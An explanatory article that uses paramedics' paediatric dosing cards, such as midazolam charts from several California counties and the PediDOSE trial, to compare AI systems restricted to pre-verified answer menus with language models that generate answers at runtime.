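# Restricting AI outputs to pre-verified menus versus generating answers at runtime

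## What a pre-verified menu is, and why children's doses are the test case

A pre-verified menu is a finite set of answers or actions that people checked before a system went into use. An AI system restricted to a menu can only pick items from that set. Language models normally compose each answer when the question arrives, so nobody has checked it before the user receives it. Ambulance services faced a similar choice long before language models existed, because their crews give small, exact doses to children whose weight they do not know.

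A paramedic treating a child in the middle of a seizure gives midazolam, a sedative that stops seizures, into a muscle or the nose. The dose depends on the child's weight. Shah, Adelgais and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for the Pediatric Dose Optimization for Seizures in Emergency Medical Services*, describe the usual routine. Ambulances do not carry scales as standard, so the paramedic lays a length-based tape beside the child to convert body length into an estimated weight and a colour zone. The paramedic multiplies that weight by a dose in milligrams per kilogram, then converts the milligrams to millilitres, because a syringe measures volume. Commercial tapes have printed doses, but these often differ from the protocol the local service must follow, so many paramedics take only the weight from the tape and calculate the dose themselves.

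For a 15 kg child, at the 0.2 mg/kg that the guideline for ambulance crews recommends and with a solution of 5 mg/mL, the sum is:

15 kg × 0.2 mg/kg = 3 mg

3 mg ÷ 5 mg/mL = 0.6 mL

Both lines are simple arithmetic, but a decimal point can be misplaced in either. Someone who remembers 0.2 as 2 gets 30 mg. Someone who calculates 3 mg correctly but writes 6 mL instead of 0.6 mL also gives 30 mg, ten times the intended dose. A slip in the other direction gives the child 0.3 mg, which is probably too little to work. Units can also be confused, and a 33 lb child entered as 33 kg gets 6.6 mg. Decimal errors can also happen after the arithmetic is done. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* covers 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, six of them decimal errors. In one, staff set a pump to 0.3 mL an hour when the prescription was for 0.03.

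The alternative is to read one volume off a card. For children of 15 to 18 kg, the white zone on County of San Diego EMS's *ALS Pediatric (<15) Drug Chart* (2025) lists 0.6 mL (3 mg) of midazolam into the nose or muscle. The paramedic still has to measure the child and fill the syringe correctly, but somebody has already done the multiplication and division, once, at a desk. The National Association of EMS Physicians, the American society for doctors who oversee ambulance care, recommends this arrangement in *Medication Dosing Safety for Pediatric Patients* (2020). It rates calculation at the patient's side as a very high risk for error and calls for tools that list doses in millilitres and have the local medical director's prior approval.

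### Three designs

The San Diego card is a *fixed table*. Each entry is one dose for one drug, one route and one weight band, and a reviewer can check every one. The bands make dosing somewhat coarse. An 18 kg child falls in the same band as a 15 kg child and gets the same 3 mg, which is 0.17 mg/kg instead of 0.2.

A *verified formula* is a checked calculation that ordinary software runs on a case's numbers. For the 18 kg child it returns 3.6 mg, or 0.72 mL. People set the method in advance, but the software calculates each result, and nobody may well ever have looked at the figure 0.72. The check therefore has to cover the equation, the units and the limits, which are easy to forget. Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Color Code Drug Doses* (2025) sets intravenous midazolam at 0.1 mg/kg with a maximum of 5 mg. Without that maximum, the formula would return 8 mg for an 80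 kg teenager.

*Runtime generation* means composing the answer when the case arrives. It can be hard to distinguish from using a verified formula, because a language model can also hand its sums to ordinary software. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on 1,100 medical calculation cases. In one arm, the model did the arithmetic in its own text. In another, it wrote a short program for each case, which restricted software then ran. A further arm used a library of 22 calculators that the researchers had written by hand. The model-written program executes its arithmetic as reliably as the library does, but it counts as runtime generation because the model wrote it after the case arrived and no person has read it.

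A model given a checked protocol still generates each answer at runtime rather than selecting it from a pre-verified menu. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) put their hospital's full dosing protocol for tacrolimus, a drug against transplant rejection, into the instructions of GPT-4, by then an old model. It produced identical outputs in 163 of 211 repeats of identical cases, and in 183 with stricter instructions. Software running the protocol as a formula would have matched on all 211.

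Fixed tables and verified formulas both let people do the checking before a case arrives, when no child is seizing in front of them and a second person can review the work. Orange County EMS's *Pediatric Medication Volume Dose by Weight* (2026), a draft card revised in August 2026, contains the kind of error this checking can catch. Its entry for a seizing child of 15 to 18 kg is 3 mg, or 0.6 mL, of midazolam. From the third page on, the midazolam lines give the solution's strength as "5 mg/kg" instead of the "5 mg/mL" on earlier pages. Anyone who read that as a dose would calculate 75 mg for a 15 kg child, which is 25 times too much. The volumes beside the misprint are correct, and the card still has placeholders for its release date, so there is time to fix it. Any menu spreads both its reviewers' corrections and the errors they miss to everyone who uses it. If this error had been in a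 volume and every reviewer had missed it, every crew in the county would have repeated it.

### Building, selecting, covering, falling back

A menu system has four parts, and all of them appear on the first page of the Los Angeles County list, which has been in force since 1998.

*Building* means deciding what goes on the menu and checking it. Los Angeles County calculates its doses from a standard list of drugs and requires every ambulance agency to stock each drug at the listed strength. This requirement is part of the check because 0.6 mL is the right volume only if the vial holds 5 mg/mL.

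*Selecting* means matching a case to a menu entry. The selector can be a person or a model; in Los Angeles it is a paramedic with a tape. A selector can make a mistake even when the menu is correct. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 22 clinically significant medication errors, three of which occurred when staff took the wrong dose information from a standard reference book, the British National Formulary for Children.

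A menu's *coverage* is the share of real cases for which it holds a suitable entry. The Los Angeles doses cover children weighing 3 to 36 kg. Coverage also applies to a library of formulas. The 22 calculators of Ocampo Osorio and colleagues could handle 440 of the 1,100 test cases, or 40%, and returned nothing for the others.

A system's fallback is what it does with an off-menu case, one for which no entry is suitable. Los Angeles County gives the adult dose to a child longer than the tape. San Diego has a separate page for these children, which lists fixed doses for most drugs but only an amount per kilogram for lidocaine and sodium bicarbonate, so the paramedic has to calculate those doses. A system can also decline to answer (abstention) or pass the case to a person or a more capable system (escalation). For example, under Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Seizure* (2024),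 a paramedic may give a child under 12 two doses of midazolam and must then call a hospital if the seizure continues. The fallback to worry about is a forced choice, which nobody designed and in which an off-menu case gets the nearest entry even though it does not fit.

### Why nobody can check a runtime answer beforehand

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and the software draws one, which affects every later draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that when a setting called temperature is zero, the software should always pick the most likely token; above zero, chance plays a part. In practice, answers vary even at zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He gave one model the same request about the physicist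 Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They varied because the server handles requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and batch size changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues found that such variation is largest for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

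A change in how a chatbot words someone's birthplace is harmless, but a change in a dose may not be. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three patients with failing kidneys, two of them children, and repeated the same prompts in fresh sessions. The highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 50% on average for the most consistent system, OpenEvidence, and by 469% for ChatGPT. These were hard cases, for which experts often give a range, and the chatbots were the versions available from July to September 2025. Somewhat later models also varied. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, repeat queries gave a different treatment recommendation from the first in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro,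 23% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the percentages may not apply to current models.

Variation is the smaller part of the problem because engineers can remove it. When He changed the software so that the order of addition stayed fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The larger part is that identical answers can still be unchecked. Cases reach a language model as free text, in more wordings than anyone could list, and *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* points to evidence that rephrasing a question without changing its meaning can change the answer, as can an update to the model. A hospital could use a model to build a menu by running it over every question the hospital expects, having pharmacists correct the answers, and storing the results.

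Testing a model that generates answers at runtime can show how often it is right on similar cases. A high rate may be all that a given use requires, but it doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, the model's average scores stayed about the same over three runs, yet any two runs disagreed on roughly 3% to 5% of the individual classifications. A person can still check a runtime answer after the model generates it, but that moves the checking back to the bedside, while the patient waits.

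### What dosing cards can and cannot tell us about AI

Children's doses make a good test case mainly because the answers are numbers. Researchers can measure how far a dose is from the recommended one and count any dose beyond a stated limit as an error, without having to judge whether an answer was helpful. Ambulance services have also used precomputed doses for decades, long enough for researchers to measure error rates with and without them. Shah and colleagues are now comparing four age-based doses with the usual calculation in 20 American cities.

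A "recommended" dose is right or wrong only relative to a protocol, though, and protocols differ. For a 15 kg child given the same drug through the nose, San Diego's card lists 3 mg, Orange County's draft lists 1.5 mg, and Los Angeles County, which sets seizure doses by age, lists 2.5 mg. A card can therefore be a perfect copy of a protocol that is itself open to dispute.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two other ways. In an ambulance, the person choosing the dose can see the child and notice if the tape gives an absurd weight. A model choosing from a menu may have only a written description, and will miss whatever the description leaves out. A dose is also an unusually simple answer, a single number that anyone can look up by drug, route and weight. Treatment plans and replies to worried parents can't be looked up this way, so it is harder to list all the acceptable answers and to tell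 which one fits.

The ambulance studies compare the card with a person doing mental arithmetic under stress, which makes the arithmetic worse. A language model can also get a dose wrong, but not because it panics, so a card that outperforms a frightened paramedic has not been shown to outperform a model. Even the evidence on people is limited. *Medication Dosing Safety for Pediatric Patients* found little research from ambulances and had to extrapolate from hospitals. The size of any reduction in errors is the finding least likely to transfer to models. The most likely to transfer are the lessons about how people build the list and which patients it misses, since these depend least on who does the selecting.

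## How a menu is built, checked and kept current

The people who build a menu list the cases it should cover, group them into bands, set one answer per band, check the answers, publish them, and revise them when something changes. PediDOSE, the trial in which Shah and colleagues replaced calculated midazolam doses with four fixed ones, is a useful example because the researchers published how they drew the bands.

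### Four doses for 20 cities

The cases are children aged 6 months to 13 years whom a paramedic sees having a seizure. The bands are based on age because a parent can usually give a child's age even when nobody knows the weight. If nobody knows the age either, the paramedic uses the colour zone on a length-based tape. Every service in the trial stocks midazolam at 5 mg/mL, so each dose also corresponds to a single volume.

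| Age | Dose | Volume | Expected share of cases |
|--|--|--|--|
| 6 to 16 months | 1.25 mg | 0.25 mL | 5% |
| 17 months to 5 years | 2.5 mg | 0.5 mL | 40% |
| 6 to 11 years | 5 mg | 1 mL | 47% |
| 12 to 13 years | 10 mg | 2 mL | 8% |

The trial excludes children who are allergic to midazolam's family of drugs, are known or presumed to be pregnant, or have growth that the paramedic judges to be severely restricted. Los Angeles County, which takes part in the trial, doses children with severely restricted growth by weight. Neither the trial nor the county makes an exception for children who are heavy for their age.

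The trial's funder, the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, asked the researchers to start the fixed doses at age 2, to match an earlier fixed-dose trial. An independent safety board then had to review the data before the fixed doses could extend to children of 17 to 23 months, then 12 to 16 months, then 6 to 11 months. The local menus reflect these steps. Los Angeles County's *PediDOSE Study*, a poster for crews, has weight-based doses up to 16 months, while the county's July 2025 list has them only up to 11 months.

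PediDOSE is a stepped wedge trial, in which whole groups move from the old treatment to the new one at staggered dates and in random order. Every two months, one of the 20 metropolitan areas learned that it would switch next and had up to six months to plan and train. Seizures during training are not counted under either treatment. Researchers can compare areas that have switched with areas that have not on the same date, so they should not mistake a general improvement in care over the four years for an effect of the new doses. The researchers decided against randomising individual children because each crew would have had to use two protocols at once. Families can withdraw a child from data collection, but they cannot choose the old dosing, because the local service no longer uses it.

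The main outcome is whether the child is still having a seizure on arrival at hospital. Specialists judge this from a quick recording of brain waves where possible, and otherwise the researchers rely on notes from doctors, nurses or paramedics. They also count children who need help breathing, because too much midazolam or too long a seizure can cause breathing problems. They planned to include 4,840 children, enough to give an 87% chance of detecting a fall in the share still having a seizure from 39% to 29%. DataLookout's *Pediatric Dose Optimization for Seizures in Emergency Medical Services*, which tracks the trial's registry entry, shows the target rising to 6,000 and then 6,700.

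The trial has no results yet, either in its methods paper of December 2025 or in the publications on *Pediatric Dose Optimization for Seizures in EMS (PediDOSE)*, a page by PECARN, the research network behind the trial. Enrolment closed on July 31, 2026. In *PEDiDose Research Study End*, a memo to the crews of Utah's Unified Fire Authority, Ayres (2026) expects many papers in the coming year and tells crews to keep using the age-based doses in the meantime. The trial's design had every participating service switch to the new menu by the end, so the menu is likely to be standard practice in all 20 metropolitan areas before anyone knows whether it works better.

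Even a clear result will be hard to attribute to the menu alone. The new protocol also restricts crews to giving midazolam through the muscle or the nose, and has them give it before testing blood sugar. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they will not be able to separate the effects of the three changes. The old protocols also differed from one another. Crews in Los Angeles County already had a table with doses for each kilogram of weight, so for them the trial compares the new menu with a finer one.

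### The price of a band

Putting several weights in one band saves a calculation but costs some accuracy. Suppose one dose serves every child from a to b kilograms and is exactly right for a child of c kilograms. The lightest child gets c/a times the right amount, an overdose of c/a − 1. The heaviest gets c/b times the right amount, an underdose of 1 − c/b. Raising c makes the overdose larger and the underdose smaller, so the worst error is smallest when the two are equal:

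c/a − 1 = 1 − c/b

c = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

worst error = (b − a) ÷ (b + a)

For a band of 15 to 18 kg at 0.2 mg/kg, the best dose is about 3.3 mg, with a worst error of 3 ÷ 33, or 9%. San Diego's card lists 3 mg, which is exactly right at 15 kg and 17% low at 18 kg. San Mateo County Emergency Medical Services' *Pediatric Dosing Guide* (2025) seems to follow the same convention. Its calcium chloride doses for the pink, red, purple, yellow and white zones are 120, 160, 200, 240 and 300 mg. At the 20 mg/kg on Los Angeles County's list, these are right for children of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 15 kg, the lightest in each zone. The builders may have preferred underdosing to overdosing. Using the lightest child's dose nearly doubles the worst error but rules out overdoses from banding.

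The number of weight bands depends only on the ratio between the heaviest and lightest child's weights and on how large a dosing error the builders will accept. To stay within 30%, the heaviest child in a band can weigh at most 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or 1.86, times as much as the lightest. A menu for children of 8 to 46 kg spans a ratio of 5.75 and so needs three bands. For midazolam at 0.2 mg/kg, these could be 2 mg for children of 8 to 14 kg, 3.5 mg for 14 to 25 kg, and 6.5 mg for 25 to 46 kg. Staying within 20% takes five bands, within 10% nine, and within 5% eighteen. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of entries to check for every drug on the menu.

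PediDOSE's doses double from each band to the next, which makes for convenient volumes. But wherever the builders set a boundary, two children of almost the same weight on either side of it get doses per kilogram that differ by a factor of two. At best, they can choose a boundary where one dose is a third too low and the other a third too high. Between the 2.5 mg and 5 mg doses, that boundary is 18.75 kg, where the smaller dose is 0.13 mg/kg and the larger is 0.27 mg/kg.

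Shah and colleagues nevertheless say that, for children of median weight for their age, their doses are within 30% of the target, at 0.14 to 0.26 mg/kg. That limit can't hold on every day of childhood. The dose doubles on a child's sixth birthday, but the child weighs the same as the day before, so the dose per kilogram doubles too. Since 0.26 is less than twice 0.14, the dose must be outside the range on at least one of those two days. The limit can only hold for representative weights, such as one for each year of age.

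Doses for individual children can be much further from the target. A 25 kg five-year-old gets 2.5 mg, or 0.1 mg/kg, which is half the target. A 16 kg six-year-old gets 5 mg, or 0.31 mg/kg, which is 56% above it. *PediDose Seizure Protocol Change* (Ayres, 2025) tells crews to go by exact age, not to correct for size by eye, unless the child is exceedingly small. It adds, "Please do not deviate from this."

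How much these errors matter depends on the drug. The formula above treats an overdose and an underdose of the same size as equally bad, but for midazolam they may not be. Shah and colleagues cite studies, mostly from emergency departments and dental sedation, that found 0.2 to 0.5 mg/kg safe and effective. If the menu's builders accepted that whole range, two doses would cover 8 to 46 kg: 4 mg up to 20 kg and 9.2 mg above. One reason to aim lower is that an ambulance crew has less help at hand than a hospital if a child stops breathing. By this evidence, though, the small six-year-old is within the safe range and the heavy five-year-old is well below it, yet the protocol makes an exception only for small children. The trial tests the researchers' hypothesis that a roughly right dose given quickly stops more seizures than a calculated dose that is late or wrong. That is plausible, but the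 average could improve while heavy children do worse.

### Checking the entries

Somebody then has to check that every printed volume agrees with the dose in milligrams, the strength of the solution and the underlying dosing rule. Most of this is arithmetic that software can do for a whole table in seconds. It would find small inconsistencies in Los Angeles County's July 2025 list. On the page for 17 kg, the morphine and lidocaine doses both work out to 0.425 mL, but the list gives 0.43 mL for one and 0.42 mL for the other.

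That difference is harmless, but rounding can introduce a larger error than banding does. The draft card from Orange County EMS lists 8 micrograms of fentanyl, a strong painkiller, for a small baby, which is 0.16 mL at 50 micrograms per millilitre. The card rounds this to 0.2 mL, which contains 10 micrograms, 25% more than the dose printed beside it. One decimal place is too coarse for a baby's small doses. The card's makers state in a footnote that all volumes are rounded, but they may not have known how large the error is here.

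Recalculating doses from weight alone would miss a third kind of error. Los Angeles County's list sets glucagon, a drug for low blood sugar, at 0.5 mg for children under one and 1 mg from then on. The page for 10 kg covers children of about 11 to 14 months but gives only the 1 mg dose. An 11-month-old of that weight has two official doses, depending on which page the paramedic opens. The same page does split midazolam doses at that age, so the builders apparently overlooked the cutoff for glucagon. Errors like this occur at the edges of bands, where two rules meet, and a reviewer is most likely to find them by checking each entry for the youngest, oldest, lightest and heaviest child it covers.

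None of these checks shows that the rule itself is right. In American ambulance services, that medical judgement belongs to the local medical director, a doctor who answers for what the crews do. Sacramento County's seizure protocol has signature lines for the medical director and for the administrator of the ambulance system. Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Color Code Drug Doses Change Log* (2024) records that the county signed and dated its list again in October 2024 with "no significant changes". Signing an unchanged list again is useful because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had been reviewed recently or forgotten.

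### Publishing and labelling

A new menu has to replace every copy of the old one, because any old chart left in a drug box would still look official. For the switch on November 1, 2025, Ayres arranged classes, a video for those who missed them, flyers for the stations, charts for the back of every ambulance and for every drug box, and QR codes for the crews' tablets.

Version labels are supposed to prevent such mix-ups. Each page of Los Angeles County's list carries its revision date, and the first page also names the version it replaces. Someone holding two versions can use these labels to tell which is newer, but someone holding only the older one cannot tell from them that it has been replaced. The county's Department of Health Services publishes an online index for this purpose, where the current dose list is dated August 1, 2026, the day after PediDOSE enrolment closed. Anyone still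 using the July 2025 list, with its glucagon doses, would have to check the index to find out that it is out of date.

A label also has to change when the content does. Sacramento County Emergency Medical Services' *Pediatric Seizure* (2023) sets the midazolam dose at 0.1 mg/kg into the muscle, up to 4 mg, or 0.2 mg/kg into the nose, up to 6 mg. *Pediatric Seizure* (2025), a draft effective November 1, 2026, doubles the muscle dose to 0.2 mg/kg and raises both limits to 10 mg. Another draft from the same agency keeps the 2023 muscle dose and halves the nasal dose to 0.1 mg/kg. All three have the document number 9008.03. The two drafts also have the same approval and effective dates, and nothing in their headers distinguishes them, but for a 15 kg child the first gives 3 mg through the nose and the second gives 1.5 mg.

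A record of a change is most useful when it gives both the old and the new wording, as San Diego County's *Protocol Changelog* (2026) does. Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Color Code Drug Doses Change Log* (2025) lists only a "Revision of Midazolam Maximum Single Dose", without either number. A paramedic who remembers the old maximum cannot tell from this entry whether it has gone up or down.

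### How correct entries go stale

An entry that was correct when it was signed can be wrong a year later, even if nobody has changed it. The most common cause may be a drug shortage. If a service runs out of midazolam at 5 mg/mL and buys it at 1 mg/mL, a crew following a card that lists 0.6 mL for a 3 mg dose would give only 0.6 mg. If the card was written for 1 mg/mL and the crew has the stronger solution, the listed 3 mL would contain 15 mg. In both cases the card's dose in milligrams is still correct, but the volume is wrong. San Mateo's guide prints the strength above each drug's doses, so a paramedic who compares it with the vial can catch the mismatch.

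*Medication Dosing Safety for Pediatric Patients* cites a review of 1,929 American drug shortages. Shortages of acute care drugs lasted a median of 242 days, and a quarter of them lasted more than 624 days. The document therefore recommends dosing tools that a service can change quickly and everywhere at once, which is easier with a screen than a laminated card. A service can also plan for a shortage in advance. Sacramento County's draft lets crews use diazepam, a related drug, during a widespread midazolam shortage. However, it gives the dose as 0.1 mg/kg, so crews would again have to calculate it from the patient's weight.

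Entries can also be wrong for a place from the start. *Prehospital Care for the Adult and Pediatric Seizure Patient* compared the protocols of California's 33 ambulance agencies and found doses of midazolam given through the nose ranging from 0.1 to 0.2 mg/kg. A company that prints one tape for the whole state can therefore match only some of the agencies. One county can also have two menus at once. In March 2023, Sacramento County Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Pediatric Seizures* introduced a separate seizure policy that applied only to the city fire department's part in PediDOSE, so a child's dose depended on which ambulance came.

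Finally, the rule behind the entries can change. If Sacramento's draft takes effect as written, every chart based on the old muscle dose will give children half the new amount. A verified formula is easier to update than a fixed table, because a programmer changes one number and all later results use it, while somebody has to replace and check the table's entry in every band. Trials can lead to several revisions in quick succession. According to the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Drug Reference* (2026), the county added PediDOSE's doses in April 2024, changed the entry for the oldest children that July, and redrew the bands for infants a year later.

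When an AI system reads its menu from one central file, a correction reaches every user at once, which avoids most of the problems with old copies. Someone still has to notice that the vials, the local protocol or the guideline has changed. A language model that generates doses at runtime can also give outdated ones, because its training data may contain more copies of the old dose than of the new one, and there is no menu entry to correct.

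### One wrong entry, every matching case

If paramedics calculate each dose themselves and have a 1% chance of getting it wrong, about 10 children in 1,000 get a wrong dose, and the errors differ. If all 1,000 doses instead come from one menu entry that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no child gets a wrong dose and a 1% chance that all of them do. Checking the entry lowers that 1%, and it is worth far more effort than anyone could spend on a single child's dose. PediDOSE estimated that the participating services would see about 1,210 seizures a year, with 47% of those children in the band for ages 6 to 11. An error in the entry for that band could affect about 570 children a year.

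The same repetition makes a mistake easier to correct. In September 2023, Los Angeles County fixed a typing error in its fentanyl doses, where the list had "IM" (into the muscle) twice and the second should have been "IN" (into the nose). On the July 2025 list, the nasal dose is 50% larger than the injected one, so at those doses, a crew that followed the mislabelled line would have injected 50% too much. One correction removed the error for the whole county, whereas 1,000 separate miscalculations would have no single entry to correct.

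Somebody has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. A tenfold overdose would probably be noticed after a few children had received it. A dose that is somewhat too low could go unnoticed for years, because a third of the children whom paramedics see seizing are still seizing when they reach hospital, and one more would look like an ordinary failure of the drug. PediDOSE needed a planned sample of 4,840 children to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. A single ambulance service has little chance of detecting a smaller difference from its own cases.

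## How the right entry is chosen

Even an error-free card gives the wrong dose if the paramedic puts the child in the wrong band. In an ambulance, choosing the right band depends mostly on judging the child's weight.

### Weight from length and weight from age

The Broselow tape, which dates from the 1980s, is the most widely used length-based tape. Handtevy, a system from 2010, originally used length and age, but crews can now enter the child's age alone and get a typical weight. Both methods replace weight with something easier to find out and assume that the child has an average build.

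Knudsen-Robbins, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Weighty Matters*, compared ambulance crews' weight estimates with hospital scale weights for 509 children under 13 taken to a children's hospital in Orange County, California, in the first half of 2021. One agency switched from Broselow to Handtevy halfway through, and the others used Broselow throughout. Crews came within 10% of the scale weight for 51.3% of the 312 children in the Broselow group and 43.7% of the 197 in the Handtevy group. Estimates in both groups averaged between 6% and 7% too low. The Broselow tape put 42.7% of children in the right colour zone, and Handtevy put 40.7% in the right category.

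The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but they had a good chance of detecting only a gap of 15 points or more. A rough 95% interval for the observed gap runs from about 1 point in Handtevy's favour to about 16 points in the tape's. They also inferred which method crews used from each agency's policy. Only 40.3% of the weights recorded by crews under the Handtevy policy matched a weight the app offers, so some crews may have used another method.

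*Validity of Broselow tape for estimating the weight of children* compared the length-based tape with an age-based method called APLS on the same 442 children in a Chinese emergency department, which makes the comparison cleaner. The tape came within 10% of the true weight for 65.8% of the children, and APLS did so for 44.8%. Length is therefore probably a better guide than age, at least when hospital staff do the measuring.

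Neither length nor age shows whether a child is heavy for their height. One Orange County crew recorded 40.8 kg for a child who was longer than the tape and weighed 77.4 kg. Some newer tapes therefore add a judgement of build. With the tape in *Validation of the Pediatric Advanced Weight Prediction in the Emergency Room*, a clinician scores the child from 1 (very thin) to 7 (extremely obese) and measures the upper arm. This brings back some judgement by eye, and *The accuracy of emergency weight estimation systems in children*, a systematic review, includes a study in which staff guesses of weight were very inaccurate. But matching a child to a written description of build is probably easier than guessing kilograms.

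### What a misjudged weight does to the dose

A dose calculated by formula is off by the same percentage as the weight estimate, so a weight that is 20% too low gives a dose that is 20% too low. When doses are set by band, an error matters only if it puts the child in the wrong band, which changes the dose by a whole step. On San Mateo County's card, choosing one zone too low cuts the calcium chloride dose by 17% to 25%.

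A selection error can also add to the error from banding. An 18 kg child already gets 17% too little midazolam from a 3 mg entry for children weighing 15 to 18 kg. If the paramedic reads one zone too low, and that zone's entry is 2.4 mg, the right dose for a 12 kg child, the 18 kg child gets 0.13 mg/kg, a third below the target.

Only 22 of the Orange County children received a weight-based drug, in 24 doses. Half of the doses were wrong for the child's measured weight, usually because the crew had misjudged the weight and less often because it had given the wrong dose for the weight it had estimated. A card can prevent only the second kind of error. With so few doses, these proportions mean little.

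PediDOSE's age bands make selection much easier, but the dose listed for a band can be wrong for a particular child's weight. A paramedic can choose the right row for a heavy five-year-old and still give half the target dose. A fair comparison of two menus would therefore measure the final dose against the child's real weight, as well as whether the crew picked the right row.

### A model choosing among 187 replies

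An AI system can also select the entry. Systems that matched a patient's message to a prewritten reply came before generative ones, according to the survey *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025). In *Classification as Decoder* (2019), written when both kinds were in use, Shleifer, Chablani and colleagues tested a system that suggested replies for doctors to send to patients in written consultations. Most of the team worked at Curai, a health technology company.

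The menu's entries came from what doctors had already written in 100,000 consultations. Discarding replies that occurred only once left about 60,000, which software sorted into 40,000 clusters of near-identical wording. One person then spent three hours merging the 3,000 most frequent clusters into 187 groups of interchangeable replies. For example, asking how long the symptoms have lasted and asking when they began went into the same group.

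Next, the researchers trained a classifier on 72,981 examples, each pairing a conversation with the group that the doctor's next reply belonged to. Given a new conversation, the classifier computes a probability for each of the 187 groups, and the system suggests the reply from the most probable one. Experts can edit a reply without retraining the classifier, so if advice on sleep changes from 6–8 hours to 7–9 hours, they change the text once.

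Doctors then compared the suggestions with what the real doctor had written in 775 new conversations. They did the same for a generative model trained on the same company's data.

| Suggestion compared with the real doctor's reply | Chosen from 187 groups | Generated |
|--|--|--|
| Equivalent | 71% | 56% |
| Different, better | 6% | 1% |
| Different, equally good | 11% | 25% |
| Worse | 12% | 18% |

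About 91% of the real replies in the test did not exactly match any wording in the 187 groups, but doctors rated most of the suggestions as equivalent. Consultations contain many routine questions and courtesies, so a short list can cover much of what is said. A clumsy goodbye counts the same as bad advice in the ratings, so it is hard to tell how much harm the 12% could do.

In a separate test, the classifier picked the same group as the doctor only 57% of the time. Evidently a reply from another group was often just as good. A dosing menu allows much less leeway, because the entry for another drug or a distant weight band is wrong.

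The manual merging was worth the three hours it took. The resulting 187 groups gave bad replies in 11% of 100 test cases, compared with 38% for a version with 40 groups, which took 20 minutes to label, and 34% for a version with 879 groups made entirely by software. This doesn't show that 187 is the best number of groups, since nobody had reviewed the 879.

The system could also stay silent when it was unsure. Keeping only the 50% of cases in which the classifier was most confident cut the share of bad suggestions from 11% to below 2%. Judging by the 11% figure, this result appears to come from the 100-case sample. If so, there were no bad suggestions in about 50 cases, and the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

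The generative model was a descendant of GPT-2, far weaker than today's models, so its 18% doesn't show how often a current model would do worse than a doctor.

### Choosing and composing in 2026

The recent comparisons use exam questions and written cases instead of consultations. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without, and every model lost at least about 24 percentage points. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in 1,035 diagnostic cases, where seven models, most of them small, averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without.

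Lucky guesses explain some of the gap. If a model picked the right option whenever it could have produced the answer itself, and otherwise guessed among four, its score would rise from 50.9% to 50.9 + 49.1 ÷ 4, or about 63%. The other 19 points may arise because the model recognises an answer it could not recall, or rules out the alternatives. Some exam questions also have several defensible answers until the options narrow them down, which makes models look worse at composing answers than they are.

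These results favour menus only when the menu contains the right answer, as an exam's options nearly always do. Exams also give each question its own four or five options, whereas a menu in practical use is one long list for everyone. Offering options changes models' scores more than it changes which model is best. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) found a correlation of 0.948 between 23 models' multiple-choice and free-text scores on questions about hospital records.

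A menu's builders must also decide what kind of model should choose the entry. Several companies now sell "decision models", which cannot write text and return only an option and a probability for each alternative. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them with 15 set-ups of ordinary language models on 1,273 exam questions with four options. The decision models scored 68% to 89% and the language models 78% to 97%. Of the 195 pairings between the two types, the language model was significantly more accurate in 168 and the decision model in 14. Decision models were generally cheaper and faster, and the quickest typically answered in about 0.3 seconds.

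The language models seem to keep most of their advantage even when they don't reason in writing before answering. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. On a set of difficult published cases, Jev got 59.8% right and GPT-6 Sol got 82.4%, or 79.2% with its reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Sol may know more or be better at combining the details of a long case. Either way, a hospital that wants only approved answers can use a strong language model instead of one that can only pick from a list. Software can reject any answer that isn't approved, much as this study limited GPT-6 Sol to the options given.

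### Long lists and similar entries

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changed as the list of options grew and the task stayed the same. On diagnoses from hospital records, GPT-5.4, since superseded, chose correctly 98.5% of the time from 5 options, 77.5% from 160 and 49.0% from 640. Small open models did far worse, and one fell from 85% with 5 options to 9% with 160.

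Some of this is to be expected, because every added entry is another chance to go wrong. If each wrong entry had just a 0.16% chance of beating the right one, independently of the others, 159 of them would reduce accuracy to 78%. The models' scores for the correct option also fell as the list grew, and the models increasingly favoured options near the top. With 160 options, three open models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. The length of the text is not the main cause, since adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of the three models tested by at most 8.5 points.

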